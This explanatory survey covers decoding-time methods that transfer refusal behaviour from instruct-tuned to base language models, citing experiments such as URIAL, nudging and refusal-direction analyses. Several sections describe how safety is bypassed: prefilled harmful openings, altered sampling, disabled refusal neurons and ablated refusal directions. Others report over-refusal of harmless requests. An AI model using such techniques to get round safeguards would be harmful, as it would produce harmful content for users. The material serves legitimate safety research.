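# Transferring Safety Behaviour from Instruction-Tuned to Base Language Models at Decoding Time

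## What separates a base model from its instruction-tuned version?

A language model predicts text by assigning a probability to everything that could come next. Developers often release a model in two versions. The base model has learned only to continue text. The instruct model is the same network, trained further to answer requests and refuse some of them. Since about 2023, researchers have looked for ways to make a base model behave like its instruct version, especially in what it refuses, without that further training. They leave the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged and alter its predictions as it writes, usually with the help of a smaller model that has already been tuned. This is usually called decoding-time or inference-time alignment.

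### From text to probabilities

Before a model can process text, a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and spaces, and gives each one a number. The full list of tokens is the vocabulary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens for the Qwen3 models, which come from the Chinese company Alibaba. Other model families cut text differently, so the same number can stand for different strings in two models. This makes it awkward to combine the predictions of models from different developers.

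For the text so far, the model computes one raw score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $s_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three opening tokens were possible after a harmful request: "Sure", "Here" and "Sorry", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 3 to the logit of "Sorry", without changing the model's weights, raises its probability to 67% and lowers "Sure" to 24% and "Here" to 9%.

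The program then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and an answer on the next.

### What tuning adds

The Allen Institute for AI has published the training data for its Olmo 3 models along with the models themselves, so readers can follow the whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a base model trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. The next stage, called "mid-training", used 100 billion tokens of higher-quality text that leaned towards mathematics, code and question answering, and a third stage used long documents. The model was trained to predict the next token in all three stages.

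The instruct version goes through more training stages than the base model. The first is supervised instruction tuning, which *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) defines as fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses. The second is preference training, in which the developer shows the model a better and a worse answer to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training favours the ones that score well. People often call the whole sequence "instruction tuning".

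Three different things come out of it, and it helps to keep them apart.

One difference is whether the model follows the request at all. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) compared Meta's Llama-2-70B with the instruct model Meta made from it. On AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, the base model had a win rate of 3.7% and the instruct model 90.4%. On grade-school arithmetic problems, the base model got 9.6% right and the instruct model 51.8%. A low score does not necessarily mean the base model lacks the ability. An and colleagues suspect that pretraining already teaches models to understand instructions, and they test this by training models on responses without the instructions.

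Refusal is another difference, but a model can follow instructions well and still refuse very little. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model with a chat format, refused only 11.5% of the harmful requests that Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) gave it.

The last difference is style. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the base model LLaMA 1 7B, when it refused, did so in short, blunt statements, while Vicuna, an instruct model made from it, refused with long moral explanations. Style affects the measurements because the easiest way to count refusals is to look for their typical wording.

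Liu and colleagues gave Llama-2-13B, a base model, a list of hateful statements about disabled people, and it added another of the same kind. This is ordinary behaviour for a text predictor, since the most likely text after several list items is another item. When they steered the same model with a small instruct model, it answered in the style of a tuned model, declining to promote such beliefs and adding that everyone deserves dignity. Over the whole benchmark, Llama-2-13B produced toxic text 70.4% of the time, while its instruct counterpart never did.

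### Why anyone would leave the weights alone

Tuning works, but it costs money, and a developer has to pay again for each new base model. Ettinger and colleagues report that post-training their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about nine days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, out of 56 days for the whole model. At their price of $2 per GPU-hour, those nine days cost roughly $440,000. Much of the time went on repeated runs, such as running the supervised stage with four different learning rates in parallel, because good settings are hard to know in advance.

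Sometimes tuning is impossible because the owner keeps the weights private. Steering the output can still work, but only if the owner exposes the model's token probabilities, or at least the top few. A third reason for steering is that models fine-tuned for specialist fields such as medicine or finance often lose some of their refusals. An organisation may want those refusals back without retraining a model it is otherwise happy with.

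"Without separate instruction tuning" therefore means only that nobody updates the weights of the target model, the one whose output is to become safer. Most methods still take the safety signal from a guide model that was tuned in the ordinary way. Liu and colleagues, for example, used Llama-2-7B-Chat, which had been through both supervised tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback. These methods reduce the tuning needed by tuning a small model instead of a large one, or by reusing one guide for many targets, as Chawla and colleagues did with a single 3-billion-parameter guide and five targets. In exchange, every answer takes more computation.

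### How researchers count refusals

The string-match refusal rate is the share of answers that contain a phrase from a fixed list. Chawla and colleagues use 22 phrases, among them "I cannot", "as an AI" and the single words "sorry", "illegal" and "harmful", and count a match anywhere in the answer. The method takes little compute and anyone can repeat it. However, it misses polite refusals that use other words, which are common with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It also counts as refusals answers that apologise and then give the harmful instructions.

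The judged-safe rate is the share of answers to harmful prompts that a classifier model rates as not harmful. The classifier can recognise a refusal in any wording, and one widely used judge, released with the HarmBench test set, agrees with human experts about 93% of the time. But incoherent answers also count as safe, and base models produce many of them, so a base model can seem safe only because it answers poorly. On the same 687 harmful prompts, Llama-3.1-8B had a string-match refusal rate of 16.9% and a judged-safe rate of 51.7%. Chawla and colleagues attribute the difference to incoherent or repetitive output.

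*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this by having a classifier label refusal and harm separately. When the base model Olmo-3-7B did not refuse an unsafe prompt, 62% of its answers were harmful.

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, illustrate it with the questions "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" A model that reacts to the word "shoot" refuses both. Any method can score perfectly on harmful prompts by refusing everything, so a refusal rate means little without an over-refusal rate.

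The table lists the test sets common in this field and the string-match refusal rates Chawla and colleagues measured for two base models before any guidance.

| Test set | What it contains | Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Blunt harmful instructions | 520 | 17.5% | 91.9% |
| HarmBench-Standard | Plain harmful requests | 167 | 15.0% | 61.7% |
| HarmBench-Contextual | Harmful requests tied to a passage of context | 62 | 8.1% | 37.1% |
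| Sorry-Bench | Unsafe requests balanced across categories such as fraud and privacy | 440 | 10.9% | 39.5% |
| WildJailbreak (harmful part) | Harmful requests wrapped in longer, disguising text | 1,315 | 13.3% | 16.1% |
| XSTest | 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe prompts | 450 | 5.6% | 10.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Harmless requests that look harmful | 855 | 11.0% | not reported |

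The XSTest row is easy to misread. Chawla and colleagues label its refusal rate "over-refusal" and report 450 prompts. If the rate covers the whole set, a model that refused every unsafe prompt and no safe one would score 44%, and a lower score would mean it had failed to refuse some unsafe prompts. Wang and colleagues report the safe and unsafe prompts separately, which is much easier to interpret.

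### Base models that already refuse

The two models in the right-hand columns refuse harmful requests at very different rates. On AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard combined, Llama-3.1-8B refuses 16.9% of requests and Qwen3-8B-Base refuses 84.6%. A method that raises Llama's rate by fifty percentage points could raise Qwen3's by at most 15.4. The combined figure also overstates how reliably Qwen3 refuses, since three quarters of the prompts come from AdvBench, the set with the bluntest requests. On WildJailbreak, which hides harmful requests inside longer prompts, the two models' refusal rates are less than three percentage points apart.

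Base models can refuse harmful requests, although researchers used to assume that refusal came only from fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues gave 100 harmful instructions to three base models, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B, and to their instruct counterparts. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the instruct models refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models' refusals depended to some extent on whether a request was harmful.

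They also measured a "refusal direction", the average difference between a model's internal activity on harmful and on harmless instructions. Adding this direction to the base models' activity raised their refusal rate on harmful requests above 88%. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, even when the direction came from the instruct model. This suggests that tuning strengthened a mechanism the base models already had, though removing the direction had little effect on LLaMA 1.

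Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *SafeEvo*. The base models Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48.0%, 35.2% and 15.6% of harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset, respectively. The team then searched each model for a small set of neurons, under 1% of the total, that could produce refusals without the rest. Switching those neurons off cut refusals on HarmBench to below 1% and raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from between 33% and 48% to about 90%. Switching off the same number of random neurons had much less effect. An optimiser selected the neurons for their role in refusal, so the size of the effect is not very surprising, but these neurons were present before any safety tuning.

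The refusals most likely come from the training text. Transcripts of ChatGPT and similar assistants have spread across the web since late 2022, and newer base models have been trained on them. Olmo 3's training data is public, so this can be checked directly. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from its pretraining and mid-training text with paragraphs that open with phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". Olmo 3's base model refused 56.3% of the unsafe XSTest prompts and 5.5% of the safe ones. For example, it refused in all eight runs to explain how to commit a massacre, using the typical wording of an assistant, but explained how to kill a Python process every time.

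Developers include some of this text on purpose. Ettinger and colleagues put instruction data into Olmo 3's mid-training to prepare the model for later tuning. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* describes using earlier models to write trillions of tokens for pretraining, including question-answer text and instructions, and labelling the data for safety, among other things, to help with filtering. Nobody has shown that this produces the 84.6%, but it is an obvious candidate. A 2025 "base model" may therefore have been trained on many instructions before its official instruction tuning began.

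*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) provides more direct evidence from base models trained for the study, with and without regular passages of safety reflection in the pretraining text. Harmful prompts succeeded 9.89% of the time against the ordinary model, and 2.92% and 1.01% against two versions with the added passages. None of these models had yet been fine-tuned.

Leaked chatbot transcripts cannot fully explain why base models refuse, though, because LLaMA 1 learned from text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half of the harmful requests. Many of its refusals were what Kissane and colleagues call incompetent, meaning that the model claimed not to understand or not to know how. People often write such things online. The prompt also matters, because formatting it as a conversation between a user and an "assistant" makes a polite refusal a plausible next line. In a follow-up comment under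 the post, a co-author reported that Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare user-and-assistant layout and 100% once the prompt described the assistant as helpful, detailed and polite. Refusal rates for base models from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the prompt format was the same.

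## Why might safety behaviour be transferable one token at a time?

If tuning changes a model's choice of token at only a few points in an answer, another model could make those choices and leave the rest to the base model. Most guided decoding relies on this idea, which comes from a broader claim that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *LIMA*, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and tuning teaches it which format to use with people.

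Their evidence was a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that they fine-tuned on 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers. In 43% of comparisons, human raters found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better. It did less well on safety. Only 13 of the training prompts were toxic or malicious, and the model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. It was more likely to fail when the malicious intent was implicit. Thirty prompts is a small test, but it suggests that teaching a model a helpful style is easier than teaching it when to refuse.

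### How many choices change

In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked directly at how instruction tuning changes a model's choice of tokens. They had an instruct model write a whole answer by greedy decoding. At each position, they gave the base model the same question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the instruct model's next token. A position was "unshifted" if the base model ranked that token first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower.

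With Llama-2-7B and its chat version, 77.7% of token positions in answers to 1,000 questions were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The paper also reports a shifted share of 5% to 7% for three pairs of models, which does not quite match the remaining 7.8%. In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the dog. The shifted tokens were mostly words that organise an answer or set its tone, such as "However" and "Remember", along with refusal words such as "cannot" and "sorry". Shifts were more common early in an answer. After about five tokens, the instruct model's choice was on average among the base model's top five.

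These figures probably make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model predicts each token from the instruct model's text up to that point, so the test measures how it would continue a good answer that it might never have started itself. Many tokens are also easy for any model to predict, such as the second half of a long word.

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, reports a stronger test, which swaps tokens between models during mathematical reasoning. The team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. The first version's next-token probabilities were almost the same as the base model's at over 98% of positions, and the second's at over 83%. The team then let the base model write, and used a tuned model's token only where the two models' probabilities differed strongly. On the 2024 AIME, an American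 mathematics competition, swapping about 38 tokens per answer raised accuracy from 8% to 25%, which matched the first version. Matching the second version's accuracy of about 44% took around 280 tokens, or 7.8% of the answer.

So a small share of tokens can account for most of what training adds. However, the swaps were spread through the answer, and the replacement tokens came from a tuned copy of the same 32-billion-parameter model. A small guide might not have produced the same tokens. Supervised tuning also changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did, so not all tuning makes such sparse changes.

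The experiment also shows a weakness in classifying positions by rank. Where the models differed strongly, the tuned model's first choice was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues would class those positions as unshifted or marginal, yet swapping tokens there decided whether the base model solved the problem.

### Finding the positions and filling them

A method that uses this without tuning the large model has to find the positions that matter and get suitable tokens from a smaller model. Fei, Razeghi and Singh (2024) examined both problems in *NUDGING*, then built a decoding method on the results. They compared Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B with their instruct counterparts on 200 questions from each of three sets: GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and just-eval-instruct (open-ended instructions, some of them about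 safety). They called a position alignment-related if the instruct model's top token was not among the base model's top three.

Base models tended to assign low probability to their top token at these positions. When Llama-2-70B gave its top token a probability below 0.1 on GSM8K, that token differed from its instruct counterpart's choice over 90% of the time. Positions where the top probability was below 0.5 included over 80% of the alignment-related positions but made up only 11% of all positions. A program can therefore guess, without running the large instruct model, where tuning would have made a difference.

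The guess is less reassuring for safety than for style, because a base model can be confident about the first word of a harmful answer, and missing that one position could matter more than catching all the others. In the Qwen experiments, training with one of the reinforcement learning recipes also changed predictions that the base model had made confidently, and a threshold on the base model's confidence would miss those changes.

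Fei and colleagues then checked how often the large instruct model's top token was among the small instruct model's top three at alignment-related positions.

| Family | Instruct models compared | GSM8K | MMLU | just-eval-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma-2 | 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

This is a loose standard, because the small model can meet it even when its own most likely token is different. Even so, the OLMo models fail it more than half the time, so a small guide is not always a good substitute for a large one. The 69.7% for Llama-2 is an average over all kinds of instructions, and agreement on refusals could be higher or lower.

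### Safety in the first few tokens

There is some reason to expect safety behaviour to transfer one token at a time, because refusals nearly always open in the same way. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions. The model began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

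They then forced base models to open with phrases like these and let them continue on their own, and GPT-4 judged whether the results were harmful. Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time without a forced opening, 14.4% after "I apologize" and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B the figures were 85.4%, 14.1% and 1.0%. The longer phrase probably works better because "I cannot" commits the text to a refusal, while an apology alone can still be followed by an answer.

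This is the best evidence that safety behaviour could transfer through a few tokens, since a base model can already complete a refusal once it has the beginning. But every prompt in the experiment was harmful, so the researchers had in effect already decided that the model should refuse. The same opening would presumably make it refuse harmless requests too, such as one for a cake recipe. Lin and colleagues class "cannot" and "sorry" as stylistic tokens. That is fair for the wording, but deciding when to use these words requires judging the request, and a guide has to supply that judgement too.

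Qi and colleagues also measured how far tuning had changed the predictions at each position, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Here $P$ is the instruct model's next-token probabilities and $Q$ is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only "I" and "Step" could open an answer. If the instruct model gives them 90% and 10% and the base model gives them 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. If, a few tokens later, the instruct model gives two options 60% and 40% and the base model gives them 50% each, the divergence is only about 0.02.

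The team took harmful answers to the 330 instructions, written by a jailbroken GPT-3.5, and compared the two models at every position in them. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. Well into a harmful answer, then, the instruct model predicts much as the base model does. The probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a prompt $x$ shows how a model can still look safe:

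$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\times\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer's first token, and the second is the probability of everything after it. Tuning can reduce the product to zero by giving the first token zero probability, even if the rest of the answer would be certain to follow that token.

That makes the protection brittle. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers with five tokens of a harmful answer, 42.1% of the results were harmful. With 40 tokens, the figure rose to 57.0%, but over two fifths of the answers were still not harmful, so tuning had some effect beyond the opening. Changing the sampling settings, without forcing an opening, produced harmful answers to 54.9% of the instructions. This matters for guided decoding, which also changes how tokens are chosen.

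Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken the opening of a refusal. After the team trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 23.4%. They then repeated the training with a penalty that mainly kept the first five tokens close to the original model's predictions. This time the rate was 3.2%, and the summaries scored nearly as well. If specialist models lose their refusals in this way, a guide that restores the opening might restore much of the safety behaviour.

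It would also restore the weakness. Once a harmful answer is under way, the logits of a guide tuned like Llama-2-7B-Chat differ little from those of its own base model, so a method that adds this difference to the target does little to correct the answer. How many opening tokens a guide must control has to be determined by experiment. AlignBeam, a method that steers the opening of an answer, was tested at several depths.

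### Why tuning stops at the opening

Part of the explanation is that, as Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example answers for training do not start with bomb-making instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so training has nothing to penalise later in the response.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) adds an explanation based on how models learn. In supervised training, the gradient on the correct token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that token. If a base model gives the opening "I" of a refusal a probability of 0.02, the magnitude is 0.98. If it gives a later word 0.95 because the sentence so far makes that word obvious, the magnitude is only 0.05, so training acts mainly on the opening.

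Lyu and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Suppose that, beyond some position, the base model gives each next token of the training answer a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Then, at the start of tuning, the gradient of its next-token probabilities at those positions (their sensitivity to changes in the weights) has size less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ is a constant. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does the effect of training on later tokens.

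They checked the assumption on 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening in both kinds of answer. But it levelled off nearer to 0.5 than to 1, and at 0.5 the bound is $C$, which limits nothing, so the measurements support the general idea more than the theorem.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a different reason for the same pattern. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the weights that affect them receive training signals from many positions at once.

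Safety training need not be shallow. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then switches to a refusal, mixed with harmless instructions to preserve the model's usefulness. When the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied to the model, the rate of harmful answers fell from 57.0% before this training to 4.5% after it. The model's win rate on general instructions fell only slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

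Later work has found other ways to extend the effect of safety training beyond the first few tokens. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), preference training in planned stages made a model suppress unsafe tokens more strongly, raising its average suppression score over positions 20 to 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a request before committing to a decision. This training changes the model's predictions most around the decision, rather than at the first token. Guiding only the first few tokens of an answer would probably reproduce such a model's behaviour poorly, because the decision comes later.

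Even shallowly tuned models may hold more information about harmfulness than their output shows. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that when researchers insert the marker for the start of an assistant's turn partway through an answer, the model's internal activity at that marker separates harmful from harmless text, and the separation becomes clearer the longer the answer runs. Activity at the answer's own tokens gives a much weaker signal. A guide that contributes only its ordinary next-token probabilities would leave most of this information unused.

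### What tuning changes besides style

The main objection to the superficial alignment hypothesis is that it was tested on tasks where style matters a lot. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on the 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics version 46.5%, yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's answers better 84.4% of the time. In their other experiments, formatting errors levelled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more.

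These experiments did not test safety. If the pattern carries over to safety, a guide should easily pass on the wording of a refusal, but have more trouble with requests where spotting the harm takes several steps of reasoning. The result is also a reason to be cautious about judge models, which can reward an answer for sounding like an assistant.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. A language model's last layer multiplies an internal vector by a matrix $W$ to produce the logits. They froze everything else in the base model and trained only a correction $\Delta W$ to that matrix:

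$$\text{logits} = (W + \Delta W)\,f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the base model's internal vector for the text so far. The training target was the instruct model's probabilities. Any gain in the corrected model must come from reweighting tokens, because it processes the preceding text the same way the base model does.

| Llama-2 model | GSM8K, solved | AdvBench, harmful | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
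|---|---|---|---|
| 7B base | 3.7% | 66% | 34% |
| 7B base, new last layer | 14.0% | 0% | 66% |
| 7B instruct | 23.0% | 0% | 68% |
| 13B base | 6.6% | 80% | 23% |
| 13B base, new last layer | 22.6% | 0% | 55% |
| 13B instruct | 32.4% | 0% | 71% |

The new last layer recovered all of the safety gain on AdvBench but only part of the gain in mathematics. In one example, the corrected model set out a shopping sum in neat steps, as the instruct model did, but added the numbers wrongly. Refusals of blunt requests should therefore transfer well, and other benefits of tuning less completely. Chen and colleagues report that the correction can be carried from a smaller model to a larger one. But AdvBench is an easy test, and none of the datasets they used measures over-refusal.

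Fine-tuning the 7B base model on the LIMA examples also raised its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench from 66% to 84%. Learning to follow instructions made it more likely to follow harmful ones. A guide that makes a base model more helpful will therefore not necessarily make it safer.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that both critiques rely on vague definitions. They propose measuring the shortest program that brings a given model up to a given score:

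$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\,\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\,\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can use them. Under the hypothesis, many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. For example, a program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2% on GSM8K. The hypothesis is consistent with the finding that more examples keep helping, since a higher score may need a longer program. It also gives no reason to look only at the last layer, which turned out to be an inefficient place to make the change.

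The definition is clearer, but it predicts little about guided decoding. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mathematics, translation and instruction following, but not safety. A guide is also a very long program by this measure, since seven billion weights at two bytes each take up 14 gigabytes. A guide could work well even if the hypothesis were false.

Research on models' internal activity gives a more direct reason to doubt that tuning only changes the style of refusals. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B with its instruct counterpart. The internal direction that separates true from false statements was nearly the same in both models, but the refusal direction was very different. Removing the instruct model's own refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful prompts from 98% to 1%, while removing the base model's refusal direction from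 the instruct model left refusals at 95%.

Kissane and colleagues found that an instruct model's direction works in base models, so transfer seems to work only from instruct to base. This favours using a tuned model as the guide. It also suggests that methods that rely only on what the base model already has may fall short on refusals, even if they do well on facts.

How the guide was tuned should matter too. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models to refuse, using three methods. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those the other methods produced. With Gemma-2-9B, preference training cut the success rate of attacks from 72.1% to zero on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful prompts with and without disguises, but the model then refused 31.6% of the safe XSTest prompts. Supervised training on answers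 that first reason about whether a request is harmful left 7.9% of attacks successful, and the model refused only 0.8% of the safe prompts. Preference training also used a different mix of prompts, which may explain part of the difference. A guide that steers a target through its first few tokens would probably pass on its needless refusals along with the useful ones.

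## Can a base model be made to behave without a second model?

A guide model takes up memory, slows down every answer and may pass on its own needless refusals, so it is worth using only if simpler methods don't work well enough.

### A safety prompt

The simplest method is to put a safety instruction before the request. When Chawla and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B, its string-match refusal rate on AdvBench and HarmBench-Standard combined fell from 16.9% to 14.3%. They call the prompt "actively counterproductive", but the difference is about 18 answers out of 687 and could be chance, since the model sampled its answers at random. On Sorry-Bench, refusals rose from 10.9% to 15.2%, but they rose almost as much on the harmless requests of OR-Bench-Hard, from 11.0% to 14.7%. These results don't show that the prompt made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

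This is not very surprising, since a base model has had little training in obeying instructions and treats a rule at the top of the prompt as more text to continue. Although one prompt failed, another that described a polite assistant was enough to make Pythia 12B refuse. Starting every answer with a fixed refusal also produces far more refusals, including of harmless requests.

### Worked examples in the prompt

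Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in their prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Lin and colleagues, who had found that tuning mostly shifts stylistic tokens, used in-context learning to build a method called URIAL. It places the same text before every request: a system prompt (general instructions for an assistant) adapted from the one for Llama-2-Chat, followed by three questions with carefully written answers.

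The answers imitate ChatGPT's style, usually with a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing summary. One question is about renewable energy, another is about how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the third is about the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The answer to the third contains sympathy, a refusal, and a suggestion to talk to someone or report the theft. The prompt therefore includes a complete refusal before the user's request. The whole text is 1,011 tokens long, and a program can process it once and reuse the result.

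Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 800 general instructions and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 rated helpfulness and ChatGPT rated safety, each on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model and method | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain template | 3.05 | 1.57 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary examples | 3.32 | 1.97 |
| Llama-2-7B, examples similar to the request | 3.98 | 2.17 |
| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.22 | 4.29 |
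| Llama-2-7B, URIAL with 8 examples | 4.08 | 4.97 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 4.10 | 5.00 |
| Mistral-7B, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.57 | 4.92 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.36 | 4.75 |
| Llama-2-70B, plain template | 3.70 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with 1 example | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Llama-2-70B, URIAL with 3 examples | 4.72 | 4.96 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 4.50 | 5.00 |

Ordinary examples made Llama-2-7B more helpful but hardly any safer, even when a search program picked the closest matches from 800,000 question-and-answer pairs. URIAL improved both scores. It differs from the ordinary examples in the style, the system prompt and the refusal, so these rows do not show which difference made the model safer.

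The 70B model's safety score rose from 1.50 to 4.88 with a single example, the renewable energy question, which contains no refusal. For a large base model, the safety rules in the system prompt may therefore be enough once an example has shown how an assistant answers. The 7B model seems to need more examples. With five more, one of them about safety, its safety score rose from 4.29 to 4.97, though its other scores fell slightly.

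These results look much better than those of Chawla and colleagues' safety prompt. The worked examples are the obvious difference, but the models, test prompts and methods of measuring safety also differed. There is little evidence on whether URIAL avoids over-refusal. Lin and colleagues argue that it strikes a better balance than Llama-2-70B-Chat, which refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery, but they support this with individual cases, not a test set.

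### Does URIAL match tuning?

Base models using URIAL mostly follow general instructions less well than their instruct counterparts. *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) compared nine such pairs on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. On the first turn, URIAL scored higher for two models, Llama-2-70B and the first version of Mistral-7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had tested. Averaged over both turns, it scored lower for all nine.

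The gap was sometimes large, as with Llama-3-70B, which averaged 6.40 with URIAL while its instruct counterpart averaged 8.74. The second turn was the main weakness. The base version of GPT-4 scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03. This is probably partly because URIAL's examples all stop after one answer. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two turns, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still short of the instruct model's 7.73. Adding more examples helped, but scores levelled off after 10 to 30.

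They also found that some of URIAL's apparent success came from its decoding settings. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a penalty on repeated tokens. With the same settings and no examples, a later version of Mistral-7B scored 6.61 on the first turn of MT-Bench, compared with 7.00 with URIAL. Removing the written rules from URIAL's prompt made no clear difference. However, MT-Bench measures how well a model follows instructions, and rules about harmful content could still matter for refusals. The scores also don't show whether a refusal in the prompt still has an effect several turns into a conversation.

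Fei and colleagues compared URIAL with nudging, their method in which a small instruct model supplies words wherever the base model is uncertain. On open-ended instructions, URIAL scored slightly higher than nudging for Llama-2 and Gemma-2 and slightly lower for OLMo. On 11 standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, URIAL did much worse, averaging 47.6% against 57.9% for Llama-2, 59.8% against 70.3% for Gemma-2, and 16.2% against 40.8% for OLMo.

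OLMo-7B had averaged 28.9% on those tests with no examples, so URIAL's prompt made it worse. The prompt led the model to refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and its accuracy on a set of coin-flip puzzles was zero. A fixed prompt can therefore bring a strong base model close to its instruct counterpart on safety, but it can also make a weaker model refuse almost indiscriminately, which a safety score alone would not reveal.

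### Three hand-written rules

A penalty on repeated tokens is a rule that takes no account of what the user asked. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, investigated how far such rules can go. They wrote a tiny "language model" by hand and multiplied its probabilities by those of the base model:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)$$

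Here $w$ is a possible next token and $x$ is the text so far. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding to logits, so each rule works as a bonus or a penalty. There are three:

- The probability of ending the text rises slowly as the answer gets longer.
- Fifteen tokens, including "I", "<" and "should", become more or less likely by a fixed amount at every position.
- Tokens that have already appeared become less likely.

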